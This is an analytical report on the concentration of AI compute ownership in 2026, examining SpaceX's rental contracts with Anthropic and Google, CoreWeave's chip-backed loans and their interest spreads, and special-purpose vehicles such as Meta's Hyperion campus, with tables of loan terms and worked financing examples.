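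The rents already look high. Google will pay SpaceX about $8,400 a month for each chip, or roughly $11.50 an hour. To check its CoreWeave estimate, Epoch AI assumed that Nvidia's newer chips rented for $3 an hour in 2025. The comparison is inexact because SpaceX's price includes processors, memory and other equipment, and the chips may be more recent models. But Epoch AI suspected in May that Anthropic was paying a large premium. SpaceX seems to have used its power as an owner to charge high prices to tenants it was happy to supply.

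The same clause lets the tenants leave, which could cost SpaceX a large share of its revenue. One unnamed customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that it was Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK. SpaceX's entire AI business had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay that much in about eight days. SpaceX would gain financially from taking the chips back for Grok only if Grok earned roughly $37 billion a year more with them.

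According to an unconfirmed account of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts that circulated in November, the contract would not last beyond mid-2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company had announced a cancellation.

Who gains from a short notice period therefore depends on the market. During a shortage, SpaceX could find another tenant within weeks, and Anthropic would be in trouble. In a glut, Anthropic could leave for a cheaper supplier, and SpaceX would have to fill a very expensive building. In late 2026, Anthropic still had more customers than it could serve, so SpaceX seemed to have the stronger bargaining position.

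### Priority and physical access

An owner of compute can also hurt a tenant without ending the contract, by delivering late or by putting its own work first. Google protected itself against late delivery. If SpaceX did not have all the chips ready by 30 September 2026, Google could cancel after a one-month grace period or accept fewer chips for less money. It is harder for a tenant to guard against the owner putting its own work first. SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II when it agreed to rent part of the site to Anthropic, so Anthropic was to share a campus run by a competitor. If the power supply failed and only half the chips could run, SpaceX's staff would decide which half. A contract can set rules for this, but the tenant would have to find out afterwards whether the owner had followed them.

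Physical access gives the owner its most direct power, which is to turn off the machines. Anthropic could sue if SpaceX broke the agreement, but a court would probably take much longer than 90 days to decide the case. Turning off the machines doesn't destroy the model if the lab keeps copies of its parameters elsewhere. The lab would lose time and customers, but it would keep its research and could start again on other chips.

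The owner of the chips might also steal a customer's models or data. Under its contract with SpaceX, Google keeps all rights to its models and data, which makes it illegal for SpaceX to copy them but not impossible. A model has to be in the chips' memory while it runs, and the people who maintain the data center have better access to that memory than an outside hacker does. Encryption that hides a customer's work from the machine's owner reduces the risk, and a lab renting from a competitor has good reason to insist on it.

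In some cases the owner runs the lab's model itself. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers on its own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that this may take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's entire fleet. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from those sales. Because Microsoft also owns the chips and decides how many to use, it is hard to say that OpenAI uses this compute, even though it trained the models.

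### Small owners and large ones

SpaceX owned just under 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and would add only about 8 points to the concentration index. Yet it gained the right to withdraw a large part of the computing power used by Anthropic, a leading lab, at three months' notice. Amazon owned more than four times as much compute as SpaceX, but apparently has much less freedom to drop Anthropic because their contract is long.

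Google owned a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, but this did not make it independent of smaller owners. It agreed to pay about $30 billion over three years to rent chips from SpaceX, a much smaller rival with a few hundred thousand to spare. A Google Cloud spokesperson said the deal would help it meet demand, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026).

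A regulator trying to learn who could cut off a lab's compute would therefore learn more from the lab's five largest contracts than from a table of chip owners. It would need to know each contract's notice periods, the earliest date each side can leave, the rules for sharing capacity in a shortage, and the share of the lab's compute the contract covers. Anthropic's investors got some of this information in 2026 because Anthropic sold shares to the public, but a private lab has no such duty to disclose it.

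## Whether loans secured on chips bring in new owners

CoreWeave finances most of its expansion by borrowing against its chips and customer contracts, so it is the best test case for whether such loans create independent owners. It has borrowed this way repeatedly since 2023 to buy broadly similar Nvidia hardware for different customers, and as a listed company it has to publish the main terms.

### How the loan works

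In March 2026 a group of banks and investors agreed to lend up to $8.5 billion to a separate subsidiary of CoreWeave. According to CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, the subsidiary will use the money mainly to buy servers for one customer contract. It pledged nearly everything it owns as collateral, and its holding company pledged all of the subsidiary's shares. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can therefore take over a working business with chips and a customer. They have little claim on the rest of CoreWeave, which guaranteed the debt only against specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers things like fraud. If CoreWeave goes bankrupt, the separation should also prevent its other creditors from claiming these chips.

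The subsidiary can draw the money in stages until June 2027, as it buys the servers, and pays 0.5% a year on the undrawn amount. The investment analyst Kindig (2026) notes in *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* that the subsidiary had drawn only $1.26 billion by the end of March. The fee on the rest was about $36 million a year, whereas interest on the same amount would have been more than $400 million.

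The loan runs until March 2032, but the subsidiary repays it gradually. The filing gives an average life of 3.14 years for setting the fixed rate, so the subsidiary repays the average dollar about halfway through the term. By the time the chips are old, the lenders should have little left to lose if the chips can't be resold.

Lenders also set a minimum for the debt service coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = cash left after running costs ÷ interest and principal due

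From mid-2027 at the latest, CoreWeave's subsidiary has to keep this ratio at 1.15 or above. Birch, the imaginary neocloud with $24 million a year to cover payments of $21.1 million, would have a ratio of 1.14 and narrowly fail. If its customer were a hyperscaler, Birch would pass with the same chips and rent, because the lower interest rate would cut its payments to $19 million and raise the ratio to 1.26.

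Lenders may want a wider margin when they first decide how much to lend. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, put this margin at 1.3 or more for loans that Nvidia guarantees, which usually lets a neocloud borrow 70% to 80% of the price. All three work at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also sells advice to these lenders.

The customer contract is the most valuable part of the security. But the customer has to pay only if CoreWeave provides the capacity, according to *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investor newsletter based on the company's filed contracts. Lenders can therefore lose money even if Meta never misses a payment, for example because a landlord finishes a building late. They can also declare a default if the customer contract runs into serious trouble or if control of the business changes, which gives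 them some say over who may own the chips.

### Different customers, different rates

The benchmark for these loans is the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), which tracks the cost of borrowing cash overnight against US government bonds. CoreWeave's spreads over it have varied a great deal:

| Loan | Size | Customers behind it | Spread, in percentage points | Credit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
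| August 2023 | $2.3 billion | Investment-grade customer | About 6 to 8.7 (estimate) | Not known |
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | OpenAI | 4.00 | Not known |
| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 | A3 / A (low) |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | Two large customers below investment grade | 4.50 | Ba2 / BB+ |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | Several customers on contracts of about three years | 5.50 | Ba2 / BB+ |
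| December 2026 | $4.35 billion | Meta | 3.00 (offered at 3.25) | Investment grade |

The 2023 figure comes from *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026) by the venture capital firm Wing, which subtracts the benchmark from a reported total cost of 11% to 14%. The spreads from July 2025 to August 2026 come from CoreWeave's announcements. CoreWeave did not name the customer in the March filing, but Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta contracts worth at least $19 billion backed the loan.

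Wing calls this a controlled experiment because CoreWeave stayed roughly the same while its customers changed, which is a little generous, since the loans also differ in date, size and length of contract. But CoreWeave's spread doubled between March and May, when it offered lenders weaker customers, and a change in the market does not easily explain that. Lenders were becoming more relaxed that spring. Applied Digital, a developer building a data centre for CoreWeave, sold bonds at 7% in June after paying 10% the previous November, according to *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months* (Stan, 2026).

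The extra point in August is harder to interpret. CoreWeave said that its earlier loans ran no longer than the contracts behind them, but the August loan lasts about five years and its contracts average three. Lenders therefore took on the risk that customers would leave before the debt was repaid. The loan got the same ratings as the one in May, so much of the extra point may compensate lenders for that risk, but the market could also have moved.

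Lenders have also become more comfortable with this arrangement. In 2023 nobody had yet borrowed billions against AI chips, and CoreWeave paid at least 6 percentage points over the benchmark even with an investment-grade customer. By March 2026 it paid 2.25 points over. Wing estimates that on $8.5 billion this saves about $550 million a year compared with the top of the 2023 range. This drop in borrowing costs is the best evidence that chip-backed loans have made it cheaper to become an owner, at least for a company with the right customer.

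The December loan appears to have sold but may not have closed. The Business Times' *CoreWeave kicks off sale of US$4.3 billion loan tied to Meta* reported on 30 November that banks were offering it at 3.25 points over the benchmark. 聯合新聞網's *需求強！CoreWeave籌43.5億美元、認購金額破百億 成功壓低借款成本*, relaying a Bloomberg report, said that CoreWeave had sold $4.35 billion at 3 points over the benchmark by the end of that week, after investors ordered more than $10 billion. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) also describes the terms as set. But a loan is signed and funded after it is sold, and no company announcement or filing of the closing had appeared by 6 December.

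Investors paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of the new loan. If they get their money back after about three years on average, as in March, the discount adds 0.4 percentage points to their annual return.

### CoreWeave's own credit

Investors who lend to CoreWeave without a claim on particular chips want much higher returns than those who have one. On 30 November, its bonds due in 2032 were trading below 75 cents on the dollar, yielding about 16.7% a year. Five days earlier, another CoreWeave bond had yielded 18%, and the price of default insurance implied a more than 70% chance that the company would default within five years, according to The Business Times' *CoreWeave’s banks to sell US$4.5 billion Meta-tied loan next week*. Its chip-backed loans were still trading at around face value.

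The implied chance of default is a rough estimate. Traders usually assume that bondholders would recover about 40% of their money, so an insurer would lose 60 cents on the dollar. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* puts the cost of insurance in early December at about 11.7% of the debt a year. Dividing by 0.6 gives a chance of default of about 19% a year, or more than 60% over five years. The true odds are probably lower, because insurers want a profit for taking the risk. By 3 December the 2032 bonds had risen back to about 79 cents on the dollar, though insurance still cost more than twice what it had in June.

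CoreWeave's business gives lenders reason to worry. In the third quarter of 2026 it paid $846 million in interest and lost $709 million, according to *CoreWeave Aktie*. It also spent $14.5 billion on capital projects, more than five times its second-quarter revenue.

Whenever CoreWeave pledges another good customer contract to get a cheap loan secured on new chips, it also weakens its bondholders' claim. The loan's lenders get paid first out of that customer's rent, and the bondholders depend on what remains. Some of the gap between 7% on a loan and 17% on a bond therefore reflects who gets paid first, and would exist even if everyone agreed about CoreWeave's prospects.

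Still, the two prices moved so differently during 2026 that lenders must be paying most attention to the tenant. The yield on CoreWeave's ordinary bonds rose by nearly 7 points between July, when Nishball and colleagues put it at around 10%, and the end of November. The spread on a Meta-backed loan rose by only 0.75 points between March and December. In July, Nishball and colleagues compared the 5.9% fixed rate on the March loan with the roughly 5% that Meta paid on its own five-year bonds. They interpreted the 0.9-point difference as what lenders charge for relying on CoreWeave to build and run the cluster.

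CoreWeave cannot always borrow on a customer's creditworthiness. Even chips contracted to Meta need a data centre to house them, and CoreWeave is itself the tenant of the developers who build its data centres. In early 2026 Blue Owl struggled to find lenders for a $4 billion data centre in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, partly because of CoreWeave's low credit rating, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Seeks $8.5B Loan as AI Infrastructure Debt Piles Up* (2026).

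CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in December that the company had no plans to sell more high-yield bonds through 2027 at current rates. It expected $9 billion in deposits and prepayments from customers instead, according to an automated summary by MarketBeat. If that plan holds, CoreWeave's growth will depend on its customers both for the contracts it needs to get loans and for deposits that supply much of the remaining money.

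### What a higher rate costs a new owner

Suppose two neoclouds each buy a $1 billion cluster and borrow 75% of the price over five years. One has a hyperscaler as its tenant and pays 5.9%. The other has to borrow on its own reputation and pays 10%. With equal yearly payments, their costs look like this:

| | At 5.9% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $44 million | $75 million |
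| Yearly payment, including principal | $178 million | $198 million |
| Interest over five years | $138 million | $239 million |
| Cash needed each year for a coverage ratio of 1.3 | $231 million | $257 million |

The second neocloud pays about $100 million more over the life of the loan, a tenth of the cluster's price. It may also be unable to borrow the full $750 million. If each cluster brings in $231 million a year after running costs, a lender that charges 10% and requires this income to be 1.3 times the annual loan payments will lend only $673 million. The second neocloud would then have to put in $327 million of its own money instead of $250 million. In a fuller model, Nishball and colleagues found that raising the cost of debt from 5.62% to 10% cut a neocloud's pre-tax profit margin from 14.8% to 5.4%.

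A creditworthy tenant can also reduce the share of the cost an owner has to put in. One of CoreWeave's older loans advances 90% against one class of contract and 75% against another. Cape Fear Advisors says these are reportedly the contracts with Microsoft and OpenAI, respectively. For its next investment-grade loan, CoreWeave expected to borrow more than 90% of the cost of the equipment. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own can buy $10 billion of chips if lenders supply 90%, but only $4 billion if they supply 75%. This difference probably affects how fast a new owner can grow more than a percentage point or two of interest does.

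For small companies the entry price is high. Wing gives the example of 1,024 chips rented at $3.25 an hour for four years:

1,024 chips × $3.25 × 35,040 hours ≈ $117 million

A company without a credit rating has to put down 25% to 30% of that amount, or $29 million to $35 million, before the chips are in use. If it has no investment-grade customer, lenders quote rates 8 to 9 points above the benchmark. With the benchmark near 4%, the company would pay 12% to 13% a year, roughly what CoreWeave paid in 2023. CoreWeave, by contrast, typically collects 15% to 25% of a contract's value from its customers when they sign, according to Wing.

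Nebius and Lambda have also borrowed cheaply. Wing reports that Nebius raised $775 million from ten banks in July 2026 at 2.5 percentage points over the benchmark rate, and that Lambda raised $926 million in August at 3 points over. Wing's 2026 figures for CoreWeave match that company's announcements, which is some reason to trust the figures for Nebius and Lambda. Lambda's loan has an investment-grade rating and is backed by what the company calls "an investment-grade offtaker". Wing describes Nebius as borrowing against its contract with Microsoft.

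So companies other than CoreWeave can also borrow cheaply, but each of these borrowers seems to have needed a customer with a strong balance sheet. The loans are also small compared with the companies' plans. Nebius expected to spend about $22.5 billion on capital projects in 2026, and its first secured loan would cover about 3% of that. It had sold shares and other debt to fund the rest, and had $9.4 billion in cash in the spring, according to Kindig.

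CoreWeave has done most of the borrowing. Its chip-backed loans since 2023 come to about $31 billion, including $7.5 billion borrowed in 2024 and the loan it sold in December. The other neocloud loans that Wing lists, for Lambda, Nebius and Crusoe, total $2.6 billion. Fluidstack can borrow up to $10 billion from the Australian bank Macquarie, but even if it uses all of that, CoreWeave will account for about 70% of the total borrowing.

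### Hyperscalers as tenants

By Kindig's count, Microsoft had promised about $60 billion to neoclouds, including CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, by June 2026, and Meta had promised up to $62 billion. News reports confirm much of Meta's total. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Inks $14 Billion Meta Deal, Highlighting AI Demand* (2025) reports a September 2025 contract worth up to $14.2 billion, and Fortune (2026) reports another $21 billion for 2027 to 2032. The remaining $27 billion is the maximum value of a contract with Nebius.

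These are large contracts even by the industry's standards. At $3 per chip-hour, $120 billion would rent about 900,000 chips around the clock for five years. CoreWeave's fleet was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s at the end of 2025, and most of the newly rented chips will be faster than an H100.

Meta rents from CoreWeave even though CoreWeave pays more to borrow than Meta does, partly because CoreWeave can supply new chips quickly. It has often been among the first to install new Nvidia chips and says that it can have them working for customers as little as two weeks after they arrive. Renting also reduces Meta's free cash flow less in the short term than buying would, because rent is an operating cost spread over several years. Kindig presents this second reason as the sceptic's explanation, because hyperscalers are good at running data centres and hardly need a neocloud's software. Meta's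 free cash flow had turned negative by the third quarter, which makes the explanation more plausible.

For governance, the tenant's rights over the chips matter more than its reasons for renting them. CoreWeave owns the chips behind the March loan, but Meta decides what runs on them for as long as the contract lasts. Epoch AI's figures credit those chips to CoreWeave, so they will show new competition even though the chips add to the compute Meta can use. The 71% that the five hyperscalers own therefore understates how much compute they can use.

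Hyperscalers also influence which neoclouds can grow. A contract from Microsoft or Meta can cut a borrower's spread by more than 2 percentage points and reduce the money it has to put in. The hyperscaler can have this effect without owning a share of the neocloud or intending to influence its growth. When Microsoft picks Nebius over an unknown start-up, lenders will probably pick Nebius too.

Lenders' preferences also affect which customers can rent chips. Nishball and colleagues say lenders usually want a five-year contract, so most neoclouds look for large customers who will sign one. Start-ups that run AI models for other businesses will rarely commit for more than a year. In mid-2026 only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted full payment in advance. In 2023 a cloud company had to turn away start-ups that wanted short-term rentals. A neocloud with a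 five-year loan to repay has much the same reason to turn away such customers.

### How independent are the new owners?

The case for calling neoclouds independent is still fairly strong. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and now owns more than 4% of the world's AI compute, which it could hardly have bought without borrowing. No hyperscaler, such as Amazon or Google, runs it. Power over the company is concentrated, though, since its three founders had about 80% of the votes after it went public in 2025, according to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*.

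CoreWeave's customers have also become more varied. Agrawal said that one customer's share of the company's backlog, the value of work it has agreed to do, had fallen from 80% to less than 10%. He did not name the customer in the summary, but it was probably Microsoft, since the contracts with Meta and OpenAI both appear too large to be less than 10% of the backlog. Financial firms now account for more than 10%. The backlog was $104 billion in August (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*) and $132.5 billion by the end of September.

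According to public figures, OpenAI's contracts are worth about $22 billion, or a sixth of that backlog. Meta's are worth up to $35 billion, or about 27%, though CoreWeave has already delivered some of the work. Together, the two customers may therefore still account for around 40%. CoreWeave has moved from depending on one giant customer to a few very large ones, much as OpenAI did with its suppliers.

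The loans from May and August show that lenders will finance other customers if the interest rate is high enough. Investors offered CoreWeave more than it wanted both times, and in May the spread fell by half a point during the sale. The August loan matters most for access, because it lets CoreWeave rent to businesses that do not want to sign for five years. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) describes it as a shift in how lenders judge the company. A month earlier, Nishball and colleagues had written that lenders had almost no interest in deals other than five-year contracts backed by a hyperscaler. They seem to have been too pessimistic, at least about CoreWeave, the largest neocloud.

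However, $12.9 billion (69%) of the $18.6 billion in chip-backed loans that CoreWeave arranged or sold in 2026 depended on contracts with Meta. The rest cost CoreWeave between 1.5 and 3.25 percentage points more. Lenders now finance companies that serve smaller customers, but serving the biggest customers remains much more attractive.

### Neoclouds' share of the market

No published estimate gives neoclouds' combined share of AI compute, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it was between about 4% and 21% at the end of 2025. Companies outside the big five owned about 29% of all AI compute. Excluding SpaceX's chips and those in China, which made up about 8% of the total, leaves 21%. The lower limit is the share held by CoreWeave alone, about 4.3%. The true share must be well below 21%, since universities, governments and ordinary companies own chips too. ICLE's figure of about 5% for neoclouds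 is not directly comparable because it refers to revenue from all kinds of cloud services.

Chip-backed loans helped CoreWeave grow very quickly in 2024 and 2025, but not fast enough to make ownership less concentrated. The five hyperscalers still raised their share of all compute to 71%. If they had bought CoreWeave's chips themselves, their share might have been about 75%.

This may be changing. In 2026, Nvidia's smaller customers have been growing faster than its largest. Not all of that growth is dispersal, though, because some of the smaller customers buy chips to rent to Meta and Microsoft.

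A neocloud can choose its tenants more freely once its first contracts end. Agrawal expected about 130,000 of CoreWeave's chips to become available for new contracts in 2027, worth about $4 billion a year at current rents of roughly $3.50 per chip-hour. CoreWeave was already renewing contracts for older chips at prices 30% to 50% above the original ones. If such prices last, it will be able to rent those chips to start-ups and universities without needing a hyperscaler's signature to satisfy a lender. But the chips will be several years old by then. A lab training a frontier model will probably want newer ones, and CoreWeave will still need to borrow to buy those.

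## Whether special-purpose vehicles disperse control

CoreWeave sets up separate borrowers but still owns their chips. Other special-purpose vehicles make outside investors the owners. In October 2025 Meta let funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl take 80% of Hyperion, a data centre campus under construction in Louisiana. BlackRock took 80% of another Meta site, in El Paso, and in July was raising $12 billion of debt for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*). Meta could easily have borrowed in its own name. If vehicles like these disperse control over compute, the effect should be visible at Hyperion, whose bonds were the largest private debt offering ever sold.

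### Why a company with good credit would use one

In a typical vehicle, a company owned mostly by outside investors holds title to the data centre, and the hyperscaler's rent repays the debt. The hyperscaler may also take back part of the risk by giving guarantees. In a March 2026 note from the Bank for International Settlements, Eren, Krohn and Todorov call this "shadow borrowing", because the obligations work much like debt but mostly don't appear as debt in the hyperscaler's accounts.

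Borrowing through a special-purpose vehicle tends to cost more than ordinary borrowing. Meta paid a higher rate on the Hyperion bonds than its own credit required, according to IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026), and the bonds' price rose by about 10% when trading began. On $27.3 billion of debt, each extra percentage point of interest costs $273 million a year.

In return for the extra cost, Meta received about $3 billion from the venture at the start, pays no rent until 2029, and can leave after four years if it no longer needs the site. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) explains that initial data centre leases used to run for 10 to 15 years, but hyperscalers now worry that chips will become obsolete quickly or that AI will not be profitable. A banker quoted there says the companies are also opening up new sources of money before they need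 them, while a technology analyst says they simply want the cost off the balance sheet. Both explanations are probably true, since a company that reports less debt can usually borrow more.

### Hyperion

Hyperion should have just over 2 gigawatts of capacity, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. That is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Meta (2025) puts the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and networking equipment, but not the chips. If the usual rule of thumb holds and buildings are a quarter of a data centre's cost, the computers could cost another $80 billion. Meta will presumably own or rent those separately.

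Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, part of it borrowed, and Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings. A vehicle called Beignet Investor issued $27.3 billion of bonds, slightly more than the campus is expected to cost. Bondholders therefore have much more money at stake than Blue Owl's funds, which own 80% of the campus. PIMCO, the world's largest bond manager, bought about $18 billion of the bonds, and BlackRock's funds bought more than $3 billion, according to Protos' *Meta's AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared*.

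Meta has promised $12.3 billion in rent for the first four years, or about $3.1 billion a year. The bonds pay 6.58% interest and mature in 2049. If the vehicle repaid them in equal yearly amounts from 2029, it would need about $2.5 billion a year, which the rent would cover with a reasonable margin. According to *Study*, a blog post by findvalue23 that draws on S&P's report, Meta also covers construction costs more than 5% over budget and pays rent even if the buildings are late, in exchange for credits against later rent.

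The difficulty is that Meta can leave in 2033, when on the same assumptions the vehicle would still owe about $24 billion. Meta therefore gave investors a residual value guarantee, which works roughly like this:

payment = guaranteed value − market value of the campus, if that is above zero

The guaranteed value starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. Suppose it is $24 billion when Meta leaves. If the campus is then worth $30 billion, Meta pays nothing. If it is worth $15 billion, Meta pays $9 billion, provided it has met the contract's conditions for payment. The shareholders bear any loss in value down to $24 billion, and Meta bears the loss below that.

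The guarantee lasts for the first 16 years, or four of the five possible leases. If Meta signs the fifth lease, it owes rent until 2049, when the bonds mature. Bondholders can therefore look to Meta for either rent or a guarantee payment at every renewal date. This helps explain why S&P rated the bonds A+, only one level below Meta's rating. The bondholders still bear some risk. By September 2026 the bonds had fallen to 94.4 cents on the dollar, which gave PIMCO a paper loss of about $1 billion.

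If the site rises in value, Blue Owl's funds are entitled to 80% of the gain and Meta to 20%. But the funds cannot replace Meta with a tenant who will pay more, because Meta holds the options to renew. Their gain before 2049 depends largely on the rent in the later leases.

Meta decides what runs at Hyperion because it leases the whole campus. It also manages the construction, and the landlord has hired it to manage the property. CoreWeave, by contrast, has to wait for some of its landlords to restore power after a failure.

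### Colossus 2 and Saline Township

At Colossus 2 in Memphis, the outside investors own chips. xAI, now part of SpaceX, already owned the land. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly signs another blockbuster AI supply deal*, xAI planned a vehicle in late 2025 that would raise about $20 billion to buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI. Of this, $7 billion to $8 billion would be equity and up to $12 billion would be debt. The investment firm Valor runs the vehicle. Nvidia also invested in it, so Nvidia owns part of a company that buys its chips.

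Apollo (2026), an investment firm that specialises in credit, led $3.5 billion of financing for a first purchase of $5.4 billion. That left equity investors to cover about 35% of the price, close to the 40% that International Business Times UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again* had reported for the whole plan. The chips are on a triple net lease, so the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and upkeep as well as rent.

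SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists three leases with total payments of $20.2 billion and says that SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees them. Valor's investors should therefore get their rent unless SpaceX itself gets into financial trouble, although early accounts, such as the one on the investor site Longport, said most of the risk passed to Valor. The investors' remaining risk depends mostly on what the chips will be worth when the leases end. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, promised them "upside through ownership of the compute assets", but xAI reportedly has an option to buy the chips at that point, which could limit the upside.

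Valor also has close ties to SpaceX. Gracias sits on SpaceX's board, and his firm's entities held about 7.3% of the company before it went public (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*). Any influence he has over how SpaceX uses its computers probably comes more from his board seat and his friendship with Musk than from Valor's title to the chips.

The third case is a campus of more than a gigawatt in Saline Township, Michigan, where officials first voted against the project. Investors own the buildings, and Oracle rents the site and plans to use it for OpenAI. The developer, Related Digital, raised $16 billion in April 2026. Of this, $14 billion came from 7.5% bonds, and PIMCO bought about $10 billion of them, according to Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*.

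| | Hyperion | Colossus 2 chip leases | Saline Township |
|---|---|---|---|
| What investors own | Buildings, power and cooling | Chips and related equipment | Buildings |
| Shareholders | Blue Owl funds 80%, Meta 20% | Valor's fund, whose investors include Nvidia | Related Digital and Blackstone funds |
| Equity | About $7 billion in cash from Blue Owl's funds, partly borrowed | About $1.9 billion of the first $5.4 billion | About $2 billion |
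| Debt | $27.3 billion, due 2049 | $3.5 billion for the first purchase | $14 billion, due 2045 |
| Tenant | Meta | An xAI subsidiary | Oracle, for OpenAI |
| Lease | Four years, renewable up to 20 | Several years, reportedly with an option to buy | Length not public |
| Investors' main protection | Guarantee of the site's value | Guarantee of the rent by SpaceX | Rent due even on unused capacity |
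| Who decides what runs there | Meta | SpaceX | Oracle and OpenAI |
| Who gains if the asset rises in value | Shareholders, 80/20 | Valor's investors, unless xAI buys the chips | Presumably the shareholders |
| Who loses if the tenant leaves | Shareholders, then Meta | SpaceX, while the leases last | Oracle, while the lease lasts |

### What the investors can decide

Investors have the most power before they sign. The Saline Township project nearly failed to get funding, according to Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal*. Blue Owl considered investing and withdrew. Blackstone paused talks until the developer reached a settlement with the township, and then invested half of what it had first considered. Lenders also had the lease changed so that Oracle must pay for capacity it doesn't use. They worried about Oracle's borrowing, and analysts at TD Cowen found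 that some lenders wanted up to 4.5 percentage points extra on projects with Oracle as the tenant.

So investors can affect whether a data centre gets built and which companies can afford one. This gives them real power over compute, but in Michigan they used it to make their income safer. None of the known terms gives them a say in which models OpenAI trains there or which customers it serves. One investor's refusal also matters less if another will finance the project instead, as PIMCO did.

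Once the lease starts, a special-purpose vehicle's owners have very little control over how the chips are used. SpaceX can apparently use the chips it leases from Valor however it likes as long as it pays, whereas it will be able to take back the computers it rents to Anthropic at Colossus on 90 days' notice. SpaceX, not Valor, decided to rent part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) put SpaceX's original contracts with Anthropic and Google at about $26 billion a year together, more than Valor will receive from its three leases over their full terms. Those contracts cover many chips that Valor doesn't own, and it is unclear whether they cover any that it does. But a tenant that pays a fixed rent and can sublet keeps most of the profit when a shortage raises prices.

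Investors could exert control by refusing to renew a lease, but Hyperion's investors can't refuse until the late 2040s. Until then, Meta alone decides whether to stay.

A default would give lenders more power, since they could normally take over the property or force its sale. PIMCO bought about two thirds of the Hyperion bonds and 70% of those for Saline Township, so if it still held them, it would probably have the deciding vote in both places. But the Hyperion building would come without chips, so any new tenant would have to fill 2 gigawatts of space with its own computers, which few companies other than hyperscalers could afford.

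At Colossus 2, the lenders would have a claim on chips inside SpaceX's building, next to SpaceX's power plant. Wing cites estimates that a two- or three-year-old cluster is worth 50% to 70% of its original price if a buyer takes it over while it is running, but perhaps 30% to 50% in a distressed sale that requires removing the machines and breaking them up. Both ranges rest on very little data. If they are about right, lenders would have good reason to keep the chips where they are and negotiate with SpaceX.

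On this evidence, the vehicles have spread legal title, income and some risk, but hardly any control over what the computers do. They may entrench the largest companies, because investors will accept a four-year lease from Meta that they would presumably reject from a start-up. Blue Owl could offer the Hyperion campus to a rival lab if Meta left in 2033, but Meta would be most likely to leave when other companies also had little use for the site.

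### What the accounts and statistics leave out

The accounting test for control produced opposite results for Meta and xAI. Meta does not count the Hyperion vehicle's debt as its own because it says it lacks the power to direct the activities that matter most to the vehicle's finances, which it identified as finding future tenants and selling the buildings. This may be a fair reading of the rules, but those activities concern the property after Meta leaves and don't show who runs the computers until then. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the decision but called it "especially challenging" to audit.

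xAI's subsidiary sold chips to Valor and leased them back. PwC, SpaceX's auditor, concluded that the subsidiary had kept effective control of them, according to Roytburg. SpaceX therefore recorded about $9 billion as debt, as if Valor had simply made a loan secured on the chips. Reuters' *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* specifies that this applied to some of the leases. Wing's statement that the compute never touches xAI's balance sheet is therefore wrong for at least part of it.

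The accounting for Hyperion leaves a large potential liability out of Meta's reported debt. In March 2026 Meta valued its stake in the venture at $2.4 billion, but it could lose up to about $46 billion on the project. Under American accounting rules, a company counts later lease terms only when it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and guarantees only when a payment is "probable". Meta can therefore leave both out, although it will have to either renew or risk a guarantee payment.

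The rating agency Moody's objected to this in February 2026 and said it might add such obligations to companies' debt when it rates them. S&P, which Beignet Investor had hired to assess the deal, gives the guarantee no weight because an appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. But Meta is most likely to leave if demand for AI falls, and then the campus would probably be worth much less than its appraised value. Moody's has the better argument, even if Meta could comfortably afford the payment.

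By Moody's count, the five hyperscalers' lease commitments doubled in 2025 to $969 billion, and more than two thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. Most of these leases may not involve vehicles like Hyperion's. Meta's commitments on leases that had not started grew from $183 billion in March 2026 to about $347 billion by October, the latter figure according to The Business Times' *The huge lurking leverage of AI hyperscalers*.

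Special-purpose vehicles affect ownership statistics less than one might expect. Epoch AI counts chips, so selling 80% of Hyperion's buildings does not change Meta's share of the world's compute. If chips were counted strictly by title, Valor's would not count as SpaceX's, but the five hyperscalers' 71% share would stay the same because SpaceX is not one of them. Figures for how much data-centre capacity hyperscalers own themselves, like Synergy's, are more misleading. When Hyperion opens, a count based on title could classify 2 gigawatts as leased, which would wrongly suggest that Meta had become more dependent on a landlord.

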